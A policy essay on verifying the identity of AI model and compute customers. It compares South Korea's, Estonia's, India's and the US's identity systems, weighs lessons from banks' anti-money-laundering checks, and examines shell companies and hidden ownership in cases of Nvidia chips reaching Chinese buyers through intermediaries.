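The law also gave websites a reason to keep data that criminals wanted. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The details included encrypted registration numbers, which people could not easily change.

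On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. It also held that the state could achieve its aim less restrictively, for example by tracing offenders through their internet addresses after the event. In its view, the small public benefit did not justify restricting everyone's freedom of speech or risking data leaks.

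South Korea kept identity checks for other purposes but changed who carries them out. Websites mostly lost the right to collect registration numbers in 2012, and phone companies, credit bureaus and a few other approved firms now verify the user and send the website a code. One type of code is the same for a person on every site. If two AI companies received it, they could recognise a customer whom both had banned, which India's separate tokens would not allow. They could also combine what they know about their other shared customers.

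The thefts continued after the checks were moved. In 2015 attackers obtained about 750,000 fraudulent online IDs from a government-run service. In 2025 attackers stole SIM data on about 23 million customers from SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator.

These results are a reason not to identify every chatbot user to discourage bad behaviour. They are less relevant to checking a few thousand people who want access to a model's hacking abilities. A small programme collects far less data, and an applicant can't switch to a foreign service if none offers the same abilities.

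### One order in three countries

Suppose a government orders an AI company to limit a model to the country's own citizens within 24 hours. The company has 100,000 customers there. It knows their email addresses and payment details but has no connection to the national identity system.

In Estonia, nearly all the customers can prove who they are within minutes. The company needs a contract to check them, but it might be able to connect in time through an intermediary that already has one. Each login gives the company the customer's name and personal code, neither of which shows citizenship. About 15% of Estonia's residents are not Estonian citizens, so if the customers resemble the population, accepting every successful login will admit about 15,000 people whom the order bars.

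A careful engineer might at least identify e-residents from the document-type code in the certificates on Estonian cards, but many people log in with Smart-ID, which does not use the card's certificate. The simplest solution is to ask for a photograph of the ID card, which shows the holder's citizenship. Estonia therefore does well in this example partly because it requires all its adult citizens to have a card, and less because the card has a chip.

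In India the company fails earlier, because it needs government permission to use Aadhaar and is unlikely to get it overnight. Permission would not solve the problem anyway, because Aadhaar does not show nationality. In September 2025 India's Supreme Court told election officials to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, but not of citizenship, when revising the voter list in the state of Bihar.

The company could ask its Indian customers for passports, but fewer than one in ten Indians has one. An AI company's customers are probably richer and travel more, but even if they were three times as likely as other Indians to have a passport, around three-quarters of them would be shut out. Voter cards are far more common and are issued only to citizens, but they have no chip with digitally signed data, and the accuracy of the voter lists is in dispute.

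The United States has no national login for a provider to connect to. A contractor can start checking passports almost at once, since it already does this for other companies. If half of a provider's 100,000 customers have a passport, the other 50,000 lose access, and most of them are citizens. They could send a birth certificate, but it has no photograph, and many people have changed their name since birth.

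| | Estonia | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do customers have a national digital ID? | Nearly all | Nearly all | No |
| Can the company connect within a day? | Perhaps, through an intermediary | No | Nothing to connect to |
| Does the digital ID show citizenship? | Not reliably | No | No |
| What is the alternative? | A photograph of the ID card | A passport, which few have | A passport, which about half have |

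The number of customers also matters. Checking 100,000 people in 24 hours means handling slightly more than one a second. Checking 50 million would mean handling about 580 a second, and many of those who failed would need help from a person. Under the actual order of June 2026, Anthropic would have faced these problems in every country at once.

China could probably carry out such an order more easily. Resident identity cards go only to Chinese citizens, and phone companies know which document each customer used to buy a SIM card. An AI company that had only the phone number would still need the phone company or the state to tell it which document the customer used.

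### Where the models and chips are

Most of the best-known AI companies are based in countries without strong digital identity systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, as are the largest cloud companies, and the United States has no national digital ID. Among the countries with strong systems, these companies have many customers in India, but Estonia is a small market, with fewer people than many cities.

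China has strong identity systems and leading AI developers. But companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download and run these models without an account, so real-name registration does not control who uses them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital IDs for its identity checks. Large American cloud companies generally open accounts for people who provide an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and may ask for more later. Chinese cloud companies normally require customers to complete real-name verification before renting a server in mainland China, for example with a face scan linked to their ID or with a company's business licence.

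India also makes cloud companies identify their customers, though not specifically through Aadhaar. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) services to record customers' verified names and addresses, their reasons for renting the service and their "ownership pattern", and to keep these records for at least five years. The order covers much of what Egan and Heim later proposed for large AI developers, but it has no compute threshold.

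Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, responded by removing their servers from India. ExpressVPN kept offering Indian internet addresses from servers in Singapore and Britain. A company that rents out thousands of AI chips could not move them as easily, but its customers could rent from a data centre in another country.

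## What banks' customer checks have achieved

The AI schemes are modeled on the checks done by American banks, which have had to keep records on their customers and report large cash payments since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. These checks give investigators a lot of useful information, but authorities still seize only a tiny share of the money that criminals launder.

### How a bank checks a customer

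To open an account at an American bank, a furniture importer first gives its name, address and tax number, which the bank compares with incorporation papers or a company register. The bank also has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it. It must verify these people's identities, but it can normally take the company's word that they are the real owners. Banks had hoped to use a new national database to check who owns a company. In August 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives banks' reports, permanently exempted American companies from it (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). FinCEN is also preparing a rule on how banks must identify customers and owners (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*).

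The bank then gives the importer a risk score. A firm that expects to pay German suppliers $50,000 a month scores low. If the firm dealt mostly in cash or belonged to a foreign politician, the bank would ask where the money came from, and a senior manager might have to approve the account. Software also compares the names of the company and its owners with sanctions lists. It flags near matches, because Russian and Arabic names have several English spellings, so staff have to clear many innocent people.

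Once the account is open, the bank watches for payments that don't fit what the customer told it. If the importer receives $900,000 from a jeweller in Dubai and forwards it the same day, the bank's software raises an alert. An analyst may ask for an invoice and, if the explanation is poor, file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. It also reports any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason.

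As a first step, the identity check gives the bank a name to compare with the lists and the police a person to look for. But the bank notices the Dubai payment because it also asked about the importer's business.

### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the global standard for these checks. Its 40 recommendations have no legal force until states write them into their own laws. Reviewers examine each country about every ten years, according to RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, and FATF publishes lists of states with weak controls. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), an assessment of the US system, cautions that FATF's participants are often deeply involved in the system they are judging. FATF also doesn't rank its recommendations, so outsiders can't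 easily tell which failures matter most.

FATF's *Guidance on Digital ID* (2020) lets banks use digital identity for customer checks without prescribing a technology. A bank should first establish the system's assurance levels, including how it is built and who runs it, and then decide whether the system is reliable enough for the risk. A login obtained with a selfie might be good enough for a small savings account but not for a company that moves millions of dollars abroad. The guidance also dropped the assumption that a remote customer is always riskier than one who visits a branch. An AI company could assess a digital ID in the same two steps, since neither is specific to banking.

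FATF also hopes digital ID will bring more people into the banking system. It counted 1.7 billion adults without an account, 26% of whom gave a lack of documents as the main reason.

### Cheap checks in India

Indian banks used to copy a customer's documents, send them to a back office and open the account days later. With e-KYC, a service that sends a customer's details directly from the Aadhaar register, they could open an account in minutes using the customer's fingerprint. Estimates of the saving vary widely. McKinsey, a consultancy, calculated in 2019 that the cost per customer had fallen from about $5 to $0.70, while a 2023 World Bank report for the G20 put the fall at from 12 cents to 6 cents. The two estimates presumably covered different costs. For example, only one may have included staff time. The gain in speed is clearer. Reliance Jio, a phone company, used e-KYC to sign up 100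 million customers in under six months.

The share of Indian adults with a bank account rose from 53% in 2014 to 80% in 2017. Cheap identity checks probably helped, but the government was also persuading banks to open free accounts for the poor. Nearly half of account holders had not used their accounts in the previous year.

The Supreme Court interrupted this in 2018, when it stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar. It also struck down a rule that would have made people link their existing bank accounts to Aadhaar. In 2019 Parliament let banks use Aadhaar for identity checks again if customers volunteered and had another way to prove who they were. In January 2020 the central bank also allowed checks by live video. An AI company that relied on a single state identity system could lose it in the same way, so it would need a second method ready.

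India also limits what a customer can do after a weak check. Someone who opens an account remotely using only a one-time code from Aadhaar may not keep more than 100,000 rupees in it (a little over $1,000), and the bank must complete a fuller check within a year. An AI company could similarly limit how much a weakly verified customer may use its models.

### Bank-run identity in the Nordic countries

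Sweden's digital identity system, BankID, grew out of banks' customer checks. A group of banks launched it in 2003 and still owns it. A bank checks a customer's identity and issues a BankID, which the customer can use to log in to the tax agency, see medical records or sign a contract. More than 8 million people use it, in a country of about 10.6 million. Norway's banks built a similar system, and in Denmark the banks and the state run one together.

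Sweden's BankID succeeded partly because the law already required banks to identify almost every adult, so other organisations could pay to reuse the result. People also have a reason to keep their BankID login safe, because the same app controls their money and lending it to a stranger could lose them much more than a chatbot subscription. But customers need a Swedish personal identity number to get a BankID, which excludes most foreigners.

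Good digital identity did not keep criminal money out of the region's banks. Between 2007 and 2015, customers living outside Estonia moved about €200 billion through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, which later concluded that a large part of it was suspicious. Almost every Estonian had an electronic ID by then, but this did not help the bank check Russian customers or British shell companies. Swedbank, one of BankID's owners, had the same problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), it agreed in July 2026 to pay $50 million for withholding information from New York's regulator about its links with Mossack Fonseca. Mossack Fonseca was the Panamanian law firm at the centre of a 2016 leak about shell companies.

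### How much criminal money is caught

Criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, equal to 2.7% of global economic output, according to the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011). The UN estimated that authorities seized and froze less than 1% of illicit money flows. Judge and Kashyap cite the more exact UN figure of 0.2%, and a 2016 estimate of 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency. In 2023 Europol estimated that EU countries still confiscated less than 2% of organised crime's yearly proceeds.

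The best-known critique is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). According to its main figures, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), the authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over a hundred times the amount intercepted.

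The 0.1% rests on a guess, because nobody can observe how much money criminals launder. The cost estimates are not much more reliable. Many people cite surveys by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so benefits if banks think their competitors spend heavily. It put the worldwide cost at $274 billion in 2022. Banks would have spent some of this money on checking customers anyway, because they lose money to fraud too.

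A more basic problem is that seizures measure only part of what the checks are for. As Judge and Kashyap point out, a system that deterred every launderer would seize nothing, and a very poor system could seize large sums because so much criminal money was passing through. They have no doubt that the American system deters some crime, but they can't say how much.

They also describe how, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, banks could use the staff and software they already had for detecting money laundering to look for people on the new sanctions lists. By March 2023 the United States and its allies had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets. This is many times the $3 billion in Pol's estimate, though freezing assets is not the same as confiscating them, and these assets were not necessarily criminal. Most AI access rules also try to exclude particular people,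 companies or countries, so the experience with sanctions is more encouraging for them than the seizure rates are.

Some launderers avoid banks' checks by going elsewhere. Judge and Kashyap argue that launderers favour the weakest part of the system, citing cryptocurrency exchanges as an example. FinCEN announced in 2013 that its rules covered virtual currencies, but it enforced them so little that many exchanges ignored them for years. In November 2023 FinCEN and other agencies reached a $3.4 billion settlement with the largest exchange, Binance. Strict checks at Amazon and Microsoft could similarly send barred customers to a small cloud company that nobody inspects.

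### What investigators get from the reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In 1996 they filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's search portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), though some agencies also have copies in their own systems.

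Investigators nevertheless say they depend on this archive. According to IRS (2026), the US tax agency's criminal investigators searched it in 94% of their cases in 2025, and prosecutors won convictions in 98% of the cases that used it. The conviction rate is weak evidence that the archive helped, because federal prosecutors win the great majority of their cases anyway. Only 11.7% of the agency's investigations began with a bank report. In the rest, investigators already had a suspect and used the reports to learn more.

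Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses this figure to argue for abolishing the whole system. He estimates that bank reports started only about 275 of the agency's investigations in 2025. His estimate appears to count only cases that began with a suspicious activity report, and including other bank reports would raise it to a little over 300. It also covers only one agency. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to bank reports that year, although Anthony objects that FinCEN does not say how many of those cases the reports started.

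Anthony's main argument does not depend on the exact number. He argues that if the records are useful mostly after the police have a suspect, the police could get a warrant for them, and banks would not have to report millions of innocent people. This is a good argument against automatic reports but a much weaker one against identity checks, because a warrant for an account's records doesn't help the police much if the bank never found out whose account it was. A law on AI access could therefore require companies to verify certain customers and keep the records, but require them to hand the records over only for a specific investigation.

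The cash reports also show how hard it is to choose a threshold. Congress's auditors calculated that the $10,000 limit, which dates from 1972, would have been $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with inflation, and that the higher limit would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. But the IRS says that in nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025, the main suspect had a cash report below $20,000. Reports of such small sums are the most common kind, so they would turn up in many files whether or not they were useful. Regulators who want to raise a compute threshold as training runs grow will likewise have to weigh having fewer reports against losing some that might matter.

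### Closing accounts for whole groups

A bank earns very little from a small charity that works in Syria, but it could face a huge fine if some of the charity's money reached a terrorist group. Refusing all such charities is often cheaper than checking each one. FATF calls this de-risking and opposes it, because under its standard banks should assess each customer's risk.

Money-transfer businesses have suffered most visibly. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 of them that it would close their accounts. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home, stopped serving the companies that transferred it. In 2023 the US Treasury found that the customers most often affected were small money transmitters, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with little business, and that low profits were the main reason.

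Digital identity does little for these customers, though it can help people who have no documents. The bank already knew who the Somali transfer companies were, and it dropped them because of the kind of business they did and where they sent the money. An AI company could refuse a verified Iranian student in the same way, and a better ID would make that refusal more certain.

US regulators are trying to make banks less defensive. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks' programmes more by their results than by technical compliance, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). In July the Federal Reserve proposed concentrating on "significant or systemic" failures. If a bank no longer fears a penalty for every clerical error, it may be more willing to keep a risky but honest customer. Even so, in August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest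 penalty so far against a brokerage firm.

Customers often don't learn why they lost an account, partly because banks worry about revealing a suspicious activity report. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that a bank may tell a customer that a closure could be related to suspected fraud, and may ask where the customer's money came from, as long as it does not reveal the report (Morrison Foerster describes the statement). AI companies have no comparable duty of secrecy for ordinary account bans. They may have a good reason to hide the signals they used to detect a violation, but they could usually explain which rule the customer broke.

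### What carries over to compute and AI models

The compute market is in some ways easier to supervise than banking. About 335,000 institutions and other businesses file reports with FinCEN, but only a handful of companies rent out enough chips to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim expect this to keep the cost of their scheme low, because the companies are rich and few customers would cross the threshold. The advantage is smaller under the compute rule of November 2026, which applies above roughly 760 H100 chips, because many more data centres are that big and they are in many countries.

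Compute use is also easier to measure than laundered money, because a customer can use an hour of a chip's time only once and the provider knows how many hours each account has used. A launderer can move the same dollar through ten banks, each of which sees only the transfers it receives and sends. Subletting compute weakens this advantage, because the provider may not know who used the hours.

Money can be traced after it has left a bank, and another bank can sometimes stop it. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover stolen money from abroad. Victims reported losses of $362.6 million to it in the 2025 fiscal year, and FinCEN's foreign partners froze $182.2 million and returned $95.5 million of that. Nobody can recover a trained model or a dangerous chatbot answer this way once a customer has copied it elsewhere, because deleting one copy does not affect the others.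 AI checks therefore have to work before or during use.

Banks can also share information under legal protection. More than 7,200 US financial institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected laundering, and investigators can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for particular suspects. In 2025 FinCEN passed on 1,065 of these requests, naming 6,883 suspects, to nearly 14,000 institutions, which reported 64,259 matches. Congress could set up something similar for compute without making every provider report all its customers. Sending a list of suspects to a few dozen cloud companies would be much simpler, and a clear legal exemption would remove the competition-law problem that worried Egan and Heim. The companies could still search only the names that customers had given them.

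Banks' customer checks would not work for long without enforcement. From 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and most banks ignored it. After Bank of Boston then received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply across the industry, although customers also became more evasive. Today examiners regularly inspect banks' programmes. Cloud and AI companies face penalties for breaking export rules, but no agency routinely inspects how they check their customers.

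AI companies also have much less experience than banks. Banks know what laundering looks like because courts have convicted thousands of launderers and FinCEN studies the reports for new patterns. Its September 2026 analysis of online investment scams used 33,904 reports. Nobody has a comparable collection of proven cases in which customers misused a frontier model or trained a dangerous one. A risk score for AI customers would therefore rely more on guesswork, and companies might be tempted to use nationality because it is easy to look up.

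| Step in a bank | Rented compute | Model access |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Transfers well | Transfers, but hard to justify for every user |
| Find the owners | Transfers, with the same reliance on the customer's word | Useful only for business accounts |
| Score the risk | Partly; the size of the order and its stated purpose help | Poorly, for lack of past cases |
| Screen against sanctions lists | Transfers well | Transfers if the company has verified the name |
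| Monitor the account | Amount and type of use, but not the content | Transfers well, at a high cost to privacy |
| Report suspicion | Only once an agency can receive and use the reports | The same |
| Trace and recover afterwards | Does not transfer | Does not transfer |

An AI company can monitor its customers better than a bank can. A bank sees that the furniture importer paid $20,000 to a firm in Hamburg, but not whether any furniture arrived. An AI company can have software read the customer's questions and the model's answers, so it can often recognise a request for help with a cyberattack without knowing who is asking. This probably makes identity checks less necessary for most chatbot users than for bank customers. A compute provider usually can't read its customers' work, so it has more reason to find out who they are.

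The duty to report suspicious customers would be the riskiest part of the banking rules to copy. Banks face penalties if they miss a suspicious payment and have legal protection if they report an innocent one, so they have a reason to report whenever they are in doubt. Judge and Kashyap can't tell how much of the growth in reports comes from this caution and how much from more fraud or better detection. AI companies with the same incentives might send the police large numbers of private conversations, including those of novelists and security researchers. Egan and Heim's plan avoids some of this by limiting reports to compute customers who match a government-defined profile.

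## Shell companies and hidden owners

American banks can normally take a corporate customer's word for who owns it, and a company that rents out AI chips is in much the same position. A digital ID can establish that the person signing the contract is Mei Lin, a Singaporean, and a company register can confirm that she is a director with the power to sign. Neither shows whose money she is spending or who could dismiss her. A director runs a company for its shareholders and need not own any of its shares. The shareholders may be other companies, each registered in a different country and with shareholders of its own.

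### A worked ownership chain

Suppose Mei Lin's firm wants to rent 2,000 H100 chips from a data centre in Japan. A holding company in Dubai owns 60% of the firm, and Singaporean investors own the rest. A technology company in Shenzhen owns 70% of the holding company. To find the Shenzhen company's indirect stake in the firm, the data centre multiplies the shares along the chain:

70% × 60% = 42%

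A rule that bars firms more than 50% Chinese-owned and counts stakes this way would not bar Mei Lin's firm, even though the Shenzhen company controls it. The Shenzhen company has 70% of the votes in the holding company, so it can choose the directors, who cast 60% of the votes in the Singapore firm. That makes the Shenzhen company the ultimate parent, and the compute rule of November 2026 would apply.

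Some 50% rules check each ownership link separately instead of multiplying the stakes. The US Treasury's sanctions office, for example, treats a company as blocked if every link in the chain from a blocked owner is a stake of at least 50%. Mei Lin's firm would fail this kind of test because both links are above 50%.

An ownership test can also be stricter than a parent test. If three unrelated Chinese companies each hold 20% of the firm, Chinese companies own most of it but none of them is its parent.

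| Who stands behind the Singapore firm | Chinese share, by multiplying | 50% ownership test | Ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company with 70% of a holding company that has 60% of the firm | 42% | Passes | Fails |
| The same, but the Shenzhen company also holds 15% directly | 57% | Fails | Fails |
| Three unrelated Chinese companies with 20% each | 60% | Fails, if the rule adds their stakes together | Passes |
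| A Shenzhen company that lends the firm all its money but holds no shares | 0% | Passes | Probably passes |

Looking for a human owner gives yet another answer. If the Shenzhen company's founder holds 55% of it, his indirect stake in Mei Lin's firm is 55% × 42%, or about 23%. That is below the 25% at which an American bank has to identify an owner, even though he can decide everything the firm does. If the firm were British, he would have to be identified, because British law would treat the Shenzhen company's full 42% as his once he held a majority of that company.

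In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% directly or indirectly owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. Until then it had mainly restricted customers by location, and it said that companies from these regions had continued to get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The ban also covers companies controlled by such owners, so Anthropic could refuse Mei Lin's firm even though 42% is below the threshold. But it would first have to discover the chain of ownership. Its check for organisations collects a registration number, which gives it a starting point for that search but doesn't identify the owners.

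### How easily a company can hide its owner

The Shenzhen company could also put an untraceable shell company in the middle of the chain. Under FATF's standard, the authorities must be able to find a company's real owner, but in most countries they can do this only if the firm that set up the company recorded who the customer was. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested how hard it is to get an untraceable company. Around 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for customers, in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company, lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked what identity documents they would have to provide.

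The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random to test how each detail affected the replies. In the baseline version, the customer lived in a rich, low-risk country such as Norway. In another, the customer lived in a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, the customer was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, the customer mentioned FATF's rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

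Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identification. The 48% includes firms that would have accepted an ordinary passport scan instead of a certified copy, so the 22% better measures how many would have set up an untraceable company.

Findley and colleagues also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer with no identity check. In their international sample, 8.4% of all emails led to such an offer, counting those that nobody answered:

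1 ÷ 0.084 ≈ 12 firms

A customer would need about 25 attempts to get an anonymous company in tax havens but fewer than 8 in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, which used data from 1,639 firms, also found that firms in rich countries complied less with rules on identifying customers. In eight places, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, no firm offered an anonymous company. Checks by these firms can therefore work, even on some small islands with few resources.

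The firms took little notice of risk. The customer from a corrupt country got an anonymous offer as easily as the Norwegian did. The customer with the terrorism profile found it harder to get one and would have needed about 18 attempts, though one firm offered him anonymity "for an extra $25". Mentioning FATF made almost no difference. In the United States, mentioning the tax agency cut anonymous offers from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%, perhaps because American firms have more reason to fear that agency.

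More than half the emails went unanswered, and some firms may have stayed silent out of caution. The researchers then sent the silent firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. About nine in ten ignored that too, so most were probably not using silence to screen anyone out.

The results had not improved ten years later. For *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), Findley, Gullo and colleagues sent about 5,400 more emails in 2020 and 2021. Offers of anonymous shell companies rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, which was about a quarter of replies. The share of firms asking for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers call the comparison tentative because the two rounds covered different sets of firms, but countries had tightened their ownership rules in between with no visible benefit.

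Banks did not do much better. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, set up real shell companies and used them to ask banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies had obvious signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, but the banks treated these only slightly differently from the harmless ones, if at all. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which suggests that the banks followed routines rather than weighed risk against profit. The compute rule likewise relies on data centres, which have far less practice than banks, to investigate their own customers.

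These experiments may overstate how easy it is to get an untraceable company, because the researchers stopped once a firm made an offer, and some firms might have asked for a passport later. They also did not test the simplest way to get past a strict firm's checks, which is to send someone else with a real passport.

### Renting and buying through intermediaries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad openly, so they mostly had no need to hide. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was planning to use Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian company, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CNBC* (2026). Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

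A foreign subsidiary with a Chinese parent needed a licence to buy the chips but not to rent them. A Chinese group therefore had a strong reason to hide its ownership of a buyer but little reason to hide that it was a tenant. Since November 2026, large tenants have also had a reason to hide Chinese ownership.

**Megaspeed**, a Singapore company that became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, has the best-documented chain of ownership. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, a subsidiary of a Chinese games company. In March 2023, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman. That November it passed to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

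Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or around 136,000 chips, and it rented some of them to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Tan is the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). When The Straits Times visited his registered home in Singapore, a relative said he did not live there and was believed to be in China. The newspaper's reporters found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's registered address.

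Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and proof that most of their executives and owners are not Chinese nationals, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation. A company that had existed since 2015 under another name and had a Singaporean owner and director could meet both requirements without revealing where its money came from.

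Megaspeed's rental of chips to Alibaba outside China was lawful as US officials then understood the rules, though BIS now disputes some earlier arrangements. Investigators in the United States and Singapore suspect that Megaspeed also sent chips to China, which would have been illegal. In late 2024, BIS officials found advanced chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and took this as a sign that somebody might move them elsewhere.

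Nobody has proved that this happened. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, although it had put the company on its "no sell" list that June. BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. One of the five, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

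**American companies with Chinese owners.** Two days later, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that Chinese companies owned both buyers. One buyer, RiCloud AI, belongs to Shenzhen-based Yuxing InfoTech. Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026) reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and that Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic.

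This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 Nvidia servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The importer made a profit of $609,000 last year, according to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026), so the contract is worth nearly 200 times that. A bank would ask where the money was coming from. The deal may have an innocent explanation, such as outside investors backing a new line of business. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of anything, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

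The other company, Aivres, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. It changed its name after the United States blacklisted Inspur companies in March 2023. The listing did not cover Aivres, which later exported about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, some of them to Megaspeed.

Export controls mostly apply when goods leave the country, so Nvidia can normally sell to a Californian company without a licence, whoever owns it. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, but six weeks later it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Even that rule might not have covered Aivres. Deutscher calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, but according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's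 parent company, which is below the 50% threshold.

The owners of RiCloud and Aivres were not especially well hidden, since Yuxing is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, argues that most analysts only check a customer's name against sanctions and export lists, and that some assume a customer with an American address is safe. A better register of company owners would not have helped a seller who had no legal duty to check it or did not want to.

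**Proven and pending cases.** US courts have convicted some smugglers who used intermediaries. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. They had falsified paperwork about the goods and their destination. In February 2025 Singapore police charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use the servers (Lim, 2025). Singapore is convenient for such arrangements because many companies buy there for use elsewhere. According to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but chips shipped there brought in less than 1% of its revenue.

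### Ownership registers

A data centre would have to search in Singapore, Dubai and China to trace Mei Lin's firm to Shenzhen. It could do so in an afternoon if every country kept an accurate public list of company owners, but governments have been closing registers as well as opening them.

The United States has largely abandoned its own register of beneficial owners. A law Congress passed in 2021 required most American companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, and it has since made the exemption permanent. RiCloud would be exempt despite its Shenzhen parent. Even without the exemption, the register would have been little use to a data centre applying the November rule, because it was never open to the public and listed people rather than parent companies.

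A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their registers of company owners to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck this down because it interfered too much with owners' privacy, and several countries closed their registers within days. New rules from 2024 give access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists and campaign groups. Somebody about to do business with a company may also qualify if they want to avoid a link to money laundering. A data centre operator that wants to keep Chinese companies away from its chips might not qualify, because its purpose is different.

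The new EU rules also improve the data. Registers will have to check what companies tell them, and from July 2027 the whole EU will use a single method to calculate ownership. It multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds the chains together. Anyone with a total of 25% or more counts as an owner, and so does anyone who controls the company with a smaller stake. The founder with 23% would therefore count as an owner of Mei Lin's firm if it were in the EU.

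Britain kept its register public but for years did not verify the entries. Findley and colleagues found one owner listed as "Mr XXXXXX" and another as Jesus Christ, living in "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before taking office, and existing directors and controlling owners have had to do so in stages. Many can use GOV.UK One Login. This should stop people from registering invented directors, or real people without their knowledge. The check confirms that a named owner exists, but it is harder to confirm that this person actually owns the company.

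### Company identifiers and business wallets

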